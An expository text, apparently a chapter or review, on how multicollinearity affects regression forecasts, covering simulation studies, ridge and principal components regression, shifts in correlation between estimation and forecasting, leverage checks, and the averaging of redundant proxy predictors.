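The formula for normal predictors, adjusted for an intercept, gives 0.979 at any correlation, so the shortfall in the figure for collinear normal predictors comes entirely from their normal distribution and not from collinearity. The drop from 0.749 to 0.549 is an exception, where collinearity does make the forecasts less accurate. It corresponds to a rise in estimation error from roughly 0.17σ² to 0.23σ², which would raise the MSFE by about 5 per cent.

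### Simulations that vary the collinearity

Morris and Lieberman (2015), in *Prediction, Explanation, Multicollinearity, and Validity Concentration in Multiple Regression*, tested OLS forecasts over a wide range of multicollinearity, up to extreme levels. They used ten predictors and made each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix a fixed fraction of the one before. A fraction of 0.95 gives VIFs close to 1, while 0.30 gives VIFs from 340 to 2,000 and a condition number of about 50,000. For each setting they created a population of 10,000 cases, drew 1,000 samples of 40 or 100 cases, fitted a regression to each sample, and used it to forecast the whole population.

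The outcome had a variance of 1. When the predictors could explain 25 per cent of it, the MSFE averaged 0.947 at all six levels of collinearity, and when they could explain half, it averaged 0.631 at all six. The results for each sample size also agree with theory. With an intercept, the expected MSFE is σ²(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − K − 2). For the weaker relationship, this gives 1.043 with 40 observations and 0.844 with 100, and the simulations gave 1.049 and 0.845. An MSFE above 1 is worse than forecasting the mean every time, so with 40 observations and the weaker relationship, the regressions were no help in forecasting. This was because they estimated ten coefficients from only 40 noisy observations, and collinearity played no part.

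The eigenvalues of real predictors do not decline at a constant rate, and Morris and Lieberman (2018) took their pattern from 21 real data sets, with 3 to 12 predictors and 13 to 293 observations. They raised or lowered collinearity by moving variance between the first eigenvalue and the rest, up to a condition number of 22,500 (reported as its square root, 150). For every data set, they drew 10,000 samples of the original size at each level. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes never changed by more than a few ten-thousandths, and the MSFE changed even less. The MSFE was 0.0084 at all six levels for Longley's data set, which he published in 1967 to test whether computers could handle a nearly singular regression.

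The agreement is closer than 10,000 independent samples would normally produce. Morris and Lieberman fixed the correlation between the outcome and each eigenvalue direction. If they also reused the same random numbers, the predictors at one level were a recombination of those at another, and the forecasts had to be identical. The study confirms the algebra for realistic eigenvalue patterns but does not test the premises, because the cases are simulated and the new ones always come from the same population as the sample.

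Mundfrom, Smith and Kay (2018), in *The Effect of Multicollinearity on Prediction in Regression Models*, reach the opposite conclusion, that collinearity has a more than negligible effect. They start with a regression on one predictor, add a second that is correlated with it, and compare the widths of the confidence intervals around the fitted values. In one set of simulations, the predictors had correlations of 0.8 and 0.75 with the outcome. When their correlation with each other was 0.70, adding the second predictor widened the intervals by 0.081 standard deviations of the outcome with 20 observations, and by 0.031 with 100. When their correlation with each other was 0.95, the intervals widened by 0.178 and 0.072 standard deviations.

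The study's design changes how much variance the predictors explain along with their collinearity. If the correlations with the outcome stay fixed, two predictors with a correlation of 0.70 explain 71 per cent of the outcome's variance, and two with a correlation of 0.95 explain 64 per cent, which is what the first predictor explains alone. At 0.95, the second predictor therefore adds a coefficient to estimate but explains almost no additional variance, and this accounts for nearly all of the widening of the intervals. The study gives a good reason not to add a predictor that brings no new information. However, it compares regressions of different sizes and measures interval widths within the sample, so it provides no evidence that collinearity makes the forecasts of a given regression worse.

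### Validity concentration

In their 2015 study, Morris and Lieberman also tried three alternatives to OLS. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. Principal components regression uses only the few directions with the largest eigenvalues. Equal weighting gives the same weight, apart from the sign, to every standardised predictor that clearly correlates with the outcome.

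How well these methods forecast depended on what Morris and Lieberman call validity concentration, the degree to which the directions in which the predictors vary most are also the ones most correlated with the outcome. It is as high as possible in the running example, where the outcome depends only on x₁ + x₂, and would be as low as possible if the outcome were x₁ − x₂ + e. Morris and Lieberman varied validity concentration by making each direction's squared correlation with the outcome proportional to its eigenvalue raised to some power. The table gives the MSFE for the most collinear design, with 100 observations and predictors that can explain 25 per cent of the variance, so the lowest possible MSFE is 0.75. The first column gives the first direction's share of that 25 per cent.

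| Share of first direction | OLS | Ridge | Principal components | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| 70% | 0.845 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.817 |
| nearly 100% | 0.845 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.766 |

OLS has the same error in every row, as expected if its estimation error does not depend on the true coefficients. The alternatives improve as more of the explained variance moves into the first direction, because a single well-estimated coefficient then accounts for most of it. When the predictors are nearly uncorrelated, all directions have similar eigenvalues, so the explained variance concentrates less in any one of them. At VIFs of 3 to 6, the power that produced the 70 per cent row puts only 35 per cent into the first direction, and the ridge error is 0.810 instead of 0.788.

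Morris and Lieberman conclude that collinearity is an advantage for forecasting if one is willing to use other methods. This holds only when concentration is reasonably high. In the first row, where it is low, principal components and equal weights do much worse than OLS, despite the extreme collinearity. They doubt that data in the behavioural sciences often have concentration that low, which is plausible, but the study offers no data on the point. (A later section covers the gains from shrinkage.)

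### A disputed claim about ridge regression

*Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* claims that OLS forecasts more accurately than ridge regression within a feasible prediction region. This region consists of the points where strongly correlated predictors, once standardised and given matching signs, have roughly equal values. Many textbooks and papers hold that ridge regression forecasts better when predictors are collinear. The paper calls this a misconception, because the comparisons include points where nobody should be forecasting, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂ when the two always move together.

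In an earlier version of the paper, *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity*, Tsao (2018) simulated 1,000 sets of outcomes for one design with 12 observations and six predictors, including two correlated pairs. He measured errors against the noise-free outcome. At one point inside the region, the mean squared error was 0.78 for OLS and 0.83 for ridge, and at another it was 1.42 for OLS and 1.56 for ridge. At a point outside the region, the error was 9.9 for OLS and 7.8 for ridge.

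Tsao is right that large errors at such odd points do not show that collinearity harms ordinary forecasts. The claim that OLS beats ridge everywhere else is much weaker, because it rests on small differences at a few points, and Tsao reports similar results for other designs without giving figures. Morris and Lieberman's forecasts were all for cases from the same population as the sample, and ridge still had the lower MSFE in most conditions. Which method forecasts better within the region depends on the true coefficients and the amount of noise, not on collinearity alone.

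A regression on correlated predictors can forecast precisely at points that follow the correlations in the data, even outside the data's range. A standard data set records the heat that 13 cement mixtures give off. The four ingredients form two strongly correlated pairs, and the estimated noise variance is about 6. Tsao computed the variance of the OLS forecast at several points. At one point outside the range of the data, two ingredients are about 2.1 standard deviations from their means, but both pairs follow their usual pattern, and the variance is 5.3. At another point, every ingredient is within 1.8 standard deviations of its mean, but the pairs break the pattern, and the variance is 1,689.

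## What happens when the correlations change after estimation

The cement forecasts were precise at one point and useless at another because the variance of an OLS forecast depends on the direction in which the new case lies. Let x₀ be the new case's predictor values, and let vⱼ be the weights that define the direction with eigenvalue λⱼ. The variance of the forecast at x₀ is the sum, over all K directions, of

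σ²(vⱼᵀx₀)² / (nλⱼ)

Each term compares how far the case lies along a direction with how much the sample varied in that direction. This is why, in the running example with ρ = 0.99, the variance was 0.01 at (1, 1) but 2 at (1, −1). The ratio of these variances is the condition number, 199. Both predictors are one standard deviation from their means at both points, so checking each predictor separately would not distinguish the two points. Even at (3, 3), which is extreme for both predictors, the variance is only 0.09.

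Mandel (1982), in *Use of the Singular Value Decomposition in Regression Analysis*, gives an example with eight observations and two predictors. The second predictor is always close to 15 minus 0.75 times the first. He forecasts a case with values of 23 and −6, where the usual relation would put the second predictor at about −3. The forecast has a variance of 12.7σ², of which 11.9σ² comes from the one direction in which the predictors barely vary. At 23 and −3.2, which follows the pattern in the data, the variance would be under 0.4σ².

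He then makes the relation between the predictors exact. The data now lie on a line, and the fitted plane can swivel freely around it. Every such plane forecasts 45.8 for a case with values of 15 and 3.75, which is on the line. A case with values of 20 and 3.75 is off the line and has no unique forecast, although each value is well within the range of the data.

Mandel also points out that the variance formula assumes the linear model holds at the new case. With near-collinear data, we can check this only for cases that nearly follow the sample's pattern. Suppose the outcome in the running example also included the term (x₁ − x₂)². This would add 0.02 to the average outcome in the sample, far too little to notice, but 4 to the outcome at (1, −1).

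### A new correlation for every case

Suppose now that all new cases come from a population where the correlation is ρ′ instead of ρ. The true coefficients stay the same, and so do the means and variances of the predictors. The new cases have variance 1 + ρ′ along the sum and 1 − ρ′ along the difference, so the average estimation error is

(σ²/n) × [(1 + ρ′)/(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ′)/(1 − ρ)] = (σ²/n) × 2(1 − ρρ′)/(1 − ρ²)

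If ρ′ = ρ, both fractions in the square brackets equal 1, and the error is 2σ²/n, as before. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Correlation in new cases | Sample ρ = 0 | Sample ρ = 0.5 | Sample ρ = 0.9 | Sample ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

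In the last column, the MSFE nearly doubles, from 1.02 to 2.0, if the correlation disappears. Even a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 triples the estimation error. A rise in a positive correlation reduces the error, but never by more than half. If the predictors are uncorrelated in the estimation sample, the error stays the same however the correlation changes later, which is one advantage of a designed experiment.

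Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, derives the general version. If the variance along direction j changes from λⱼ to λⱼ*, the expected squared forecast error is approximately

σ²(1 + (1/n) Σ λⱼ*/λⱼ)

The damage depends on the ratio of new to old variance, so directions in which the sample barely varied are the most dangerous. In his example, an eigenvalue rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and with 100 observations this alone doubles the error variance. A larger sample reduces the damage in proportion, so with 10,000 observations the 1.0 in the table would be 0.01.

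Hendry sees this as a possible reason to prefer simpler regressions when the world is changing. The running example gives only limited support. Without x₂, the average error from estimation and omission together is 0.03 if the correlation stays at 0.99, 0.21 if it falls to 0.9 and 1.99 if it falls to zero. The full regression's errors are smaller, at 0.02, 0.11 and 1.0. Dropping x₂ improves the forecasts only if its true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, 0.71, which is also the condition for improving the estimate of β₁. Because this condition does not depend on the new correlation, a change in correlation makes the choice matter much more without changing which regression is better.

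These calculations hold the coefficients fixed, which is often unrealistic in economics. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes how the relationships among macroeconomic variables changed abruptly during the Great Recession. Hendry notes that in a system where the variables influence one another over time, their collinearity can change only if some of the system's equations change. He doubts that collinearity was an important cause of failures in macroeconomic forecasting. He thinks most of the damage came from shifts in the variables' average levels that the models did not allow for.

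If the coefficients stay the same, the damage need not last long. Suppose the correlation falls from 0.99 to zero and the forecaster refits the regression after adding ten new observations with uncorrelated predictors. The average estimation error drops from 1.0 to about 0.10, because the ten new observations contain far more information about the difference between the coefficients than the original hundred do.

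### Whether the pattern will continue, and what to do if not

Belsley (1984), in *Collinearity and forecasting*, starts from what he calls the "old saw" that collinearity does not harm forecasts as long as it continues into the forecast period. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* calls that condition "a big if". Belsley considers the case where collinearity has already harmed the estimates and is unlikely to continue. He argues that improving the estimates with prior information (information from outside the sample) should then improve the forecasts. He assembles diagnostics for judging whether the collinearity will continue and for directing the correction, and illustrates them with forecasts that use energy prices.

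The running example shows how much such information could help. Suppose an independent study has estimated β₁ − β₂ with a standard error of 0.5. The sample's own estimate has a standard error of 1.41, and the best weighted average of the two has a standard error of 0.47. If the correlation drops from 0.99 to zero, using this average reduces the average estimation error from 1.0 to 0.12. If the correlation stays at 0.99, the error falls only from 0.02 to 0.01, which hardly justifies the effort.

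The outside information has to be about the right combination of coefficients. An equally precise outside estimate of β₁ + β₂ would be almost worthless, because the sample already determines the sum to within 0.10. It doesn't have to be perfect, though. When the correlation disappears, the outside estimate of the difference improves the forecasts unless its bias exceeds about 1.5. (Ridge regression can provide some protection without any outside data.)

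To judge whether a correlation will last, we need some idea of where it comes from. Sundberg (2002), in the encyclopedia entry *Collinearity*, gives the example of toxic compounds that tend to occur in certain proportions. A regression on their concentrations can predict the toxicity of a new sample well if the proportions are about the same, even though nobody can tell from the data which compound does the harm. He thinks the crucial question is whether the collinearity is inherent in the type of data or only a product of the study's design.

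*Collinearity*, a review of methods for ecologists by Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2013), makes a similar distinction and reports how much some correlations change. In weather records from four American cities, the correlation between temperature and precipitation varied by as much as 0.2 over decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air was stronger, about 0.8, and varied by only 0.1. The review attributes this stability to a causal link between the two.

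That is somewhat reassuring, but the same fall in correlation increases the error more when the predictors were very strongly correlated to begin with. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the average estimation error by about a fifth, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 raises it sixfold.

### Simulations with a changed pattern

Dormann and colleagues also ran the most extensive test of forecasts under changed collinearity. They simulated 4,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 predictors. Twenty of the predictors formed four clusters of five, with strong correlations only within clusters. The outcome followed one of five equations, from a single linear term to a mixture of squares and an interaction, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They applied 23 methods to each data set and tested the forecasts on five kinds of new data:

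- the same collinearity as in the original data
- somewhat more collinearity
- somewhat less
- a non-linear change, in which only high values of the predictors became less collinear
- no correlation at all between the predictors

Averaged over methods and equations, forecasts on the first three kinds of new data got no worse as the collinearity in the original data increased. On the last two kinds, they got substantially worse and their errors became much more variable. Almost all methods forecast adequately when the condition number of the original data was below 100 (reported as its square root, 10), but few did when a very collinear sample was followed by uncorrelated new data. The best were a flexible method that fits bent lines, ridge regression, and the rule of keeping only the better predictor from any pair whose correlation exceeds a cutoff of 0.7 or 0.4.

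The simple rule may have succeeded largely because of the study's design. In four of the five equations, at most one predictor from each cluster affected the outcome, so discarding the others lost nothing if the rule kept the right one. Dormann and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also report that a regression with the correct equation forecast almost perfectly on every kind of new data, and conclude that collinearity is harmless when the form of the relationship is known. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because in the same four equations the correct regression contains no collinear predictors. The other methods probably forecast poorly in large part because they used the wrong predictor from a correlated cluster, which works only while the predictors in that cluster stay correlated. The variance formula accounts for imprecise coefficients but not for this kind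 of mistake.

They advise against forecasting under even moderate changes in collinearity. The averages support a milder warning, because small changes in either direction had little effect. This agrees with theory, since with 1,000 cases, doubling the variance along a weak direction adds only σ²/1,000 to the expected squared error.

Chen, Liang and Feng ran more recent experiments that mimic forecasting under climate change, using linear models and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They treated a shift in collinearity and the novelty of the predictor values as separate factors. The two are easy to confuse because both count as extrapolation. In the running example, (3, 3) has novel values but follows the old pattern, while (1, −1) breaks the pattern even though both values are ordinary.

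### Scenarios that move one predictor

Scenario forecasts often deliberately break the correlation between predictors. If a scenario raises x₁ by one unit and holds x₂ fixed, the forecast changes by β̂₁, so the standard error of that change is the coefficient's standard error, which is 0.71 at ρ = 0.99. Such a scenario must therefore meet the same requirements as inference about the coefficient, and the accuracy of the regression's ordinary forecasts does not show how reliable it is.

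An alternative is to set x₁ and let x₂ follow as it usually does. The two approaches give different answers in the running example, starting from the average case where both predictors are zero:

| Scenario | True expected outcome | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ stays at 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ follows to 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.10 |

The second forecast is far more precise, but it predicts the outcome that usually accompanies a high x₁, so someone who plans to raise x₁ alone needs the first forecast.

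Economists often make projections of the second kind, fixing the future path of some variables and filling in the rest from past relationships. *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (1983) shows how to do this with a model of ten macroeconomic variables, and uses the model to analyse a Congressional Budget Office forecast. The paper warns that such models can't automatically be interpreted as causal. A policy that changes one variable may not change the others in line with their past correlations.

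Dormann and colleagues give an ecological example. Suppose that only rainfall limits plant growth in some region, but warmer places there are also drier. A regression may attribute some of rainfall's effect to temperature, and its forecasts will be fine as long as the two stay correlated. But in a climate scenario where temperatures rise and rainfall stays the same, the regression would predict a change in plant growth that would not happen.

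### Checking a new case against the old pattern

A forecaster can detect a break in the pattern from the predictor values alone, before the outcome is known. The usual measure is leverage, which for a new case is

h₀ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀

The variance of the forecast is σ²h₀. Within the sample, leverage averages K/n and can't exceed 1, but a new case has no upper limit. Leverage is also the sum of the squared distances along the directions, each measured in standard deviations of the sample along that direction, divided by n. Splitting it up in this way shows which relation between the predictors the new case breaks. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, average leverage is 0.02, and some possible new cases compare as follows:

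| New case | Standard deviations along the sum | Along the difference | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (3, 3) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 14.1 | 2.0 |

There is no natural cut-off for leverage, but a case with more leverage than any in the sample deserves suspicion. For a given noise variance, the width of a correctly computed prediction interval is proportional to √(1 + h₀), so it grows with leverage. At (1, −1) the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as at (1, 1). The extra width is a useful warning, but the interval is still too narrow if the relationship stops being linear away from the pattern, as in Mandel's objection.

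For a batch of new cases, Dormann and colleagues suggest comparing the collinearity of the old and new data through pairwise correlations, VIFs or cluster diagrams. VIFs alone can miss the worst changes. If the correlation in the running example went from 0.99 to −0.99, both VIFs would still be 50, but the average estimation error would rise from 0.02 to 2.0. It is safer to compute the variance of the new cases along each direction of the old sample and divide it by the old variance, which gives the ratios in Hendry's formula. Neither this check nor leverage can detect a change in the coefficients themselves, because that requires outcomes for the new cases.

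## How redundant predictors stand in for one another

Leaving out one of two strongly correlated predictors usually makes a forecast only slightly worse, as long as the correlations in the sample last, because the other contains most of the same information. Predictors can substitute for one another because the coefficient of one can absorb the effect of a missing one, and because the errors in several noisy measures of the same thing can average out.

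### Absorbing a missing predictor

Split x₂ into a part that follows x₁ and a remainder, x₂ − ρx₁, which is uncorrelated with x₁ and has variance 1 − ρ². The model then becomes

y = (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ + β₂(x₂ − ρx₁) + e

A regression on x₁ alone estimates the coefficient β₁ + ρβ₂, and everything else goes into the error term. Leaving out x₂ therefore adds only β₂²(1 − ρ²) to the expected squared forecast error. In the running example at ρ = 0.99, this is 0.02.

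The shift in the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 1.99, called omitted-variable bias, harms inference but helps forecasting. If someone knew from another study that β₁ is exactly 1 and used that coefficient to forecast from x₁ alone, the added error would be 1, about fifty times as large as with 1.99. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, point out that this bias can improve forecasts from subsets of the predictors, particularly when the predictors have strong positive correlations. With three standardised predictors, for example, a regression on the first alone has the coefficient β₁ + ρ₁₂β₂ + ρ₁₃β₃, which includes part of the effect of both missing predictors.

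It also matters little which of two such predictors a regression keeps. A selection method may pick x₁ in one sample and x₂ in the next, but in the running example the forecasts are about equally accurate either way (the next section returns to unstable selection). *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) describes an experiment outside linear regression in which the predictors were whole curves, and two of them had noisy copies among the other predictors. A procedure that repeatedly removed the least important predictor discarded both originals in its first steps without making the forecasts worse, even though the originals were more strongly correlated with the outcome than their copies were.

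A high correlation does not guarantee that one predictor can replace another. Suppose the outcome is x₁ − x₂ + e, with ρ = 0.99. Leaving out x₂ adds 0.02 to the error, as before, but the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of only 0.02. The coefficient of x₁ falls to 0.01, and x₁ alone explains half of one per cent of what the two predictors explain together. In the car-seat data, height in shoes and barefoot height are nearly interchangeable for most purposes, but predicting the height of a driver's heels requires both. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, construct a similar case in which two correlated predictors together separate two groups perfectly, although the groups overlap on each predictor alone.

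### When leaving a predictor out improves the forecast

Dropping x₂ also saves something, because the regression has one coefficient fewer to estimate. For new cases that follow the sample's pattern, the average errors are

- with both predictors: 2σ²/n
- with x₁ only: σ²/n + β₂²(1 − ρ²)

The shorter regression forecasts better if β₂²(1 − ρ²) is less than σ²/n, which is the same as

|β₂| < σ/√(n(1 − ρ²))

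The right-hand side is the standard error of β̂₂ in the full regression, so the break-even rule is the same as for estimating β₁. In the running example, where β₂ = 1, the figures are:

| ρ | Standard error of β̂₂ | Error with both | Added by leaving out x₂ | Error with x₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
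| 0.999 | 2.24 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Omitting x₂ improves forecasts once its correlation with x₁ exceeds about 0.995. At 0.999, the regression without x₂ forecasts better than the true model, even though x₂ affects the outcome as much as x₁ does. For this reason, Shmueli (2011) warns in *To Explain or to Predict?* against treating the model with the best forecasts as the truest one.

Shmueli also gives a version for several predictors. Let X₂ hold the q predictors that a forecaster might leave out, β₂ their coefficients, and H₁ the matrix that turns any variable into its fitted values from a regression on the predictors that stay. Leaving out the q predictors lowers the average error if

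β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂ < qσ²

The left-hand side is the part of the omitted predictors' effect that the other predictors can't absorb, squared and summed over the sample. It is small when the omitted predictors have small coefficients, vary little, or are strongly correlated with the others, or when the sample is small. A noisier outcome raises the right-hand side.

The rule depends on the unknown ratio of the true coefficient to its standard error, which Roehrig (1984), in *Optimal critical regions for pre-test estimators using a Bayes risk criterion*, calls the "true t". In the running example, this ratio is 1.41 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.45 at ρ = 0.999, so x₂ should be kept in the first case and dropped in the second. The t-statistic from a regression is a noisy estimate of the true t, with a standard deviation of about 1.

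The textbook chapter *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging* derives a rule from a simplified version of the problem. The square of the estimated t exceeds the square of the true t by 1 on average, so a forecaster should compare it with 2 instead of 1. If the noise is normal, this rule correctly keeps x₂ in only about half of all samples at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.999 it correctly drops x₂ in about 80 per cent of them. The usual test of significance at the 5 per cent level is stricter, and at ρ = 0.99 it would keep x₂ in just 29 per cent of samples. (These mistakes are cheap. At either correlation, the choice changes the MSFE by about 1 per cent or less.)

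Roehrig shows that a forecaster with prior information can decide whether to drop x₂ without any test. Suppose the noise variance is known, and before seeing any outcomes the forecaster thinks that β₂ is as likely to be negative as positive, with a typical size of 0.5. At ρ = 0.99 the standard error of the OLS estimate of β₂ is 0.71, so the prior belief is more precise than the estimate. Dropping x₂ is then better than keeping it, whatever its estimated coefficient. Roehrig adds that a compromise between zero and the OLS estimate would beat both options, and shrinkage methods are based on such compromises.

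### Averaging out the noise

Redundant predictors can do more than replace each other. Suppose the outcome is y = f + e, where f is something that nobody observes directly, such as the general state of the economy. Each of K predictors is a proxy for f, with an error of its own:

xⱼ = f + uⱼ

Let f and every uⱼ have a variance of 1, and let the errors be uncorrelated with each other and with f. Any two proxies then have a correlation of 0.5.

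The average of the K proxies equals f plus an error with variance 1/K. The best forecast of f multiplies this average by K/(K + 1) to allow for the error, so each proxy gets a coefficient of 1/(K + 1). This forecast leaves 1/(K + 1) of f's variance unexplained, which is 0.50 with one proxy, 0.09 with ten, and 0.01 with a hundred.

As the proxies become more useful together, each one's coefficient becomes harder to estimate relative to its size. With ten proxies, each true coefficient is 0.09. If n = 100 and the variance of e is 1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so most will look insignificant even though the ten proxies together explain 91 per cent of f. By the break-even rule, dropping one of the ten would improve the forecasts very slightly. Dropping all ten on the same grounds would be a serious mistake, because the rule for a single predictor applies only when the others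 stay.

The usual collinearity measures can lead to different conclusions here. With K proxies, each proxy's VIF is 2K/(K + 1), which is always below 2, while the condition number is K + 1, which grows without limit.

Estimating K separate coefficients can easily add more forecast error than the extra proxies remove. The next table compares OLS on all the proxies with a regression on their average, which has only one coefficient. Both use 100 observations with normally distributed proxies and noise. The errors are mean squared differences between the forecast and f, so always forecasting the mean would give an error of 1.

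| Proxies | Unexplained with ideal weights | Error of OLS | Error with one coefficient on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.01 | not finite | 0.02 |

With fifty proxies, OLS does worse than always forecasting the mean, while the regression on the proxies' average gets most of the benefit. Averaging works this well because all the proxies here are equally good. In practice they rarely are, so a forecaster has to compromise between equal weights and freely estimated ones.

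When there are many proxies, losing one hardly matters. Going from ten to nine raises the unexplained share from 0.091 to 0.100, or to 0.107 if the forecaster omits the tenth proxy but keeps the old weights on the other nine. Losing the only proxy would raise it from 0.50 to 1.

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows the same thing in a data set on breast cancer. A random forest classified 97 per cent of the test cases correctly. Scrambling the values of any one predictor across the training cases lowered accuracy there by at most 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that no predictor is important. Some of them must be, given the overall accuracy, but the forest could get nearly the same information elsewhere. A new forest that used just one predictor from each correlated cluster was also 97 per cent accurate.

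This robustness depends on the method. An OLS regression may give two near-identical predictors large coefficients of opposite sign, and scrambling one of them would ruin the model's forecasts. Refitting without the scrambled predictor solves the problem, because the other predictor's coefficient can adjust to include the missing effect.

### Shared signal and shared error

Averaging proxies helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Guyon and Elisseeff show that averaging two predictors that separate two groups equally well cuts the spread within each group by a factor of √2 if their errors are independent, but that the second predictor adds nothing if the errors are identical.

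In between, let r be the correlation between the errors of any two proxies. The error of the average then has variance

r + (1 − r)/K

More proxies shrink the second term but leave the first as it is, so the variance never falls below r times that of a single proxy's error. The unexplained share of f has a corresponding limit:

| Correlation of errors, r | 1 proxy | 10 proxies | 100 proxies | Limit |
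|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

K proxies whose errors have correlation r are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/r. An unlimited supply is therefore worth ten independent proxies at r = 0.1 and just over three at r = 0.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for any set of sources with correlated errors and found them "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the gain from one more correlated expert as "usually very little". At r = 0.3, for example, going from ten proxies to eleven raises the equivalent number of independent ones from 2.70 to 2.75.

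A forecaster cannot tell from the correlations among predictors whether they share a signal or share errors. Suppose ten proxies for f have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Any two of the proxies have a correlation of 0.75, and together the ten leave 35 per cent of f unexplained. Ten proxies with uncorrelated errors of variance one third have the same correlation matrix but leave only 3 per cent unexplained. Strong correlation helps a forecast only when it comes from a shared signal. To identify its source, the forecaster needs data on the outcome or outside knowledge of how the predictors were measured.

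Economists face this problem when they summarise a large collection of macroeconomic series by a few common factors. Boivin and Ng (2003), in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, show that if the series depend equally on one factor and have independent errors, the variance of the estimated factor is inversely proportional to the number of series, though including every series twice leaves the variance unchanged.

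Adding series can even make the estimate worse. Suppose someone averages ten independent proxies and then adds ten more copies of the first. The error variance of the average rises from 0.10 to 0.33, because a single proxy's error now gets more than half the weight. Very noisy additions also do harm. Ten new series with independent errors would make the plain average of the original ten less accurate if their error variance were more than three times as large. (With ideal weights, extra series could never hurt, but ideal weights have to be estimated.)

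Boivin and Ng study 147 US series. For 115 of them, the part that the common factors leave unexplained has a correlation above 0.5 with the unexplained part of another series. Factors estimated from as few as 40 pre-selected series often gave forecasts as good as or better than those from all 147.

Shared error can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Close agreement among ten forecasters may mean they are all accurate, or that they are all making the same mistake. The spread of their forecasts reflects only the errors they do not share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average forecast is about five times what the spread would imply if the errors were independent. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* (2021) uses this effect to explain why central banks' forecasts are so often misleadingly precise. In most of the cases it examines,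 which come from the Bank of Japan, reasonable confidence bands require a correlation above 0.7.

### When the outcome itself becomes more predictable

In the running example, R² rises with correlation because positively correlated predictors reinforce each other when their coefficients have the same sign, not because they substitute for one another. With K standardised predictors, coefficients of 1 and a common correlation ρ, the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of K + K(K − 1)ρ. The same expression appears in Elliott and colleagues' formula for forecast error. With ten predictors, this variance rises from 10 at ρ = 0 to 91 at ρ = 0.9. If the noise variance is 10, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors could explain rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

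The gain in predictability here does not come from one predictor replacing another. When the coefficients have opposite signs, a higher correlation makes the outcome less predictable. For example, if the outcome is x₁ − x₂ + e, raising the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.99 cuts the predictable share of its variance from 67 per cent to 2 per cent.

Researchers who vary the correlation between predictors therefore have to decide what to hold fixed. If they fix the coefficients and the noise, they can see what happens when the same relationship operates among more strongly correlated predictors, including any change in how predictable the outcome is. They can instead adjust the noise or the coefficients to fix the strength of the signal, which is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors can explain. This compares outcomes that are equally predictable in principle,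 so it is better for testing whether a method makes good use of correlation.

Holding the predictable share fixed, rather than the coefficients, can change whether keeping x₂ improves the forecast. In the running example with fixed coefficients and ρ = 0.99, the error is 0.020 with x₂ and 0.030 without it. If the predictable share instead stays at 67 per cent, its value at ρ = 0, the noise variance must rise from 1 to 1.99, and the two regressions forecast equally well.

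Fixing the signal strength also causes a problem if the study reports errors in the outcome's original units, because the noise variance has to change with the correlation between predictors. In their first set of simulations, Cui and Hu hold the predictable share of the outcome's variance at 0.7 and compare a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring predictors with one of 0.9. In the design with 100 observations, 66 predictors and positive, slowly declining coefficients, the variance of the predictable part is about 5.5 at the lower correlation and 56 at the higher one, so the noise variance also has to rise about tenfold.

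Dividing the reported errors by the variance of the predictable part allows a fairer comparison:

| Method | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.9 | Relative error at 0.1 | Relative error at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Subset Averaging | 2.91 | 11.73 | 53% | 21% |
| Mallows model averaging | 6.55 | 65.09 | 119% | 116% |

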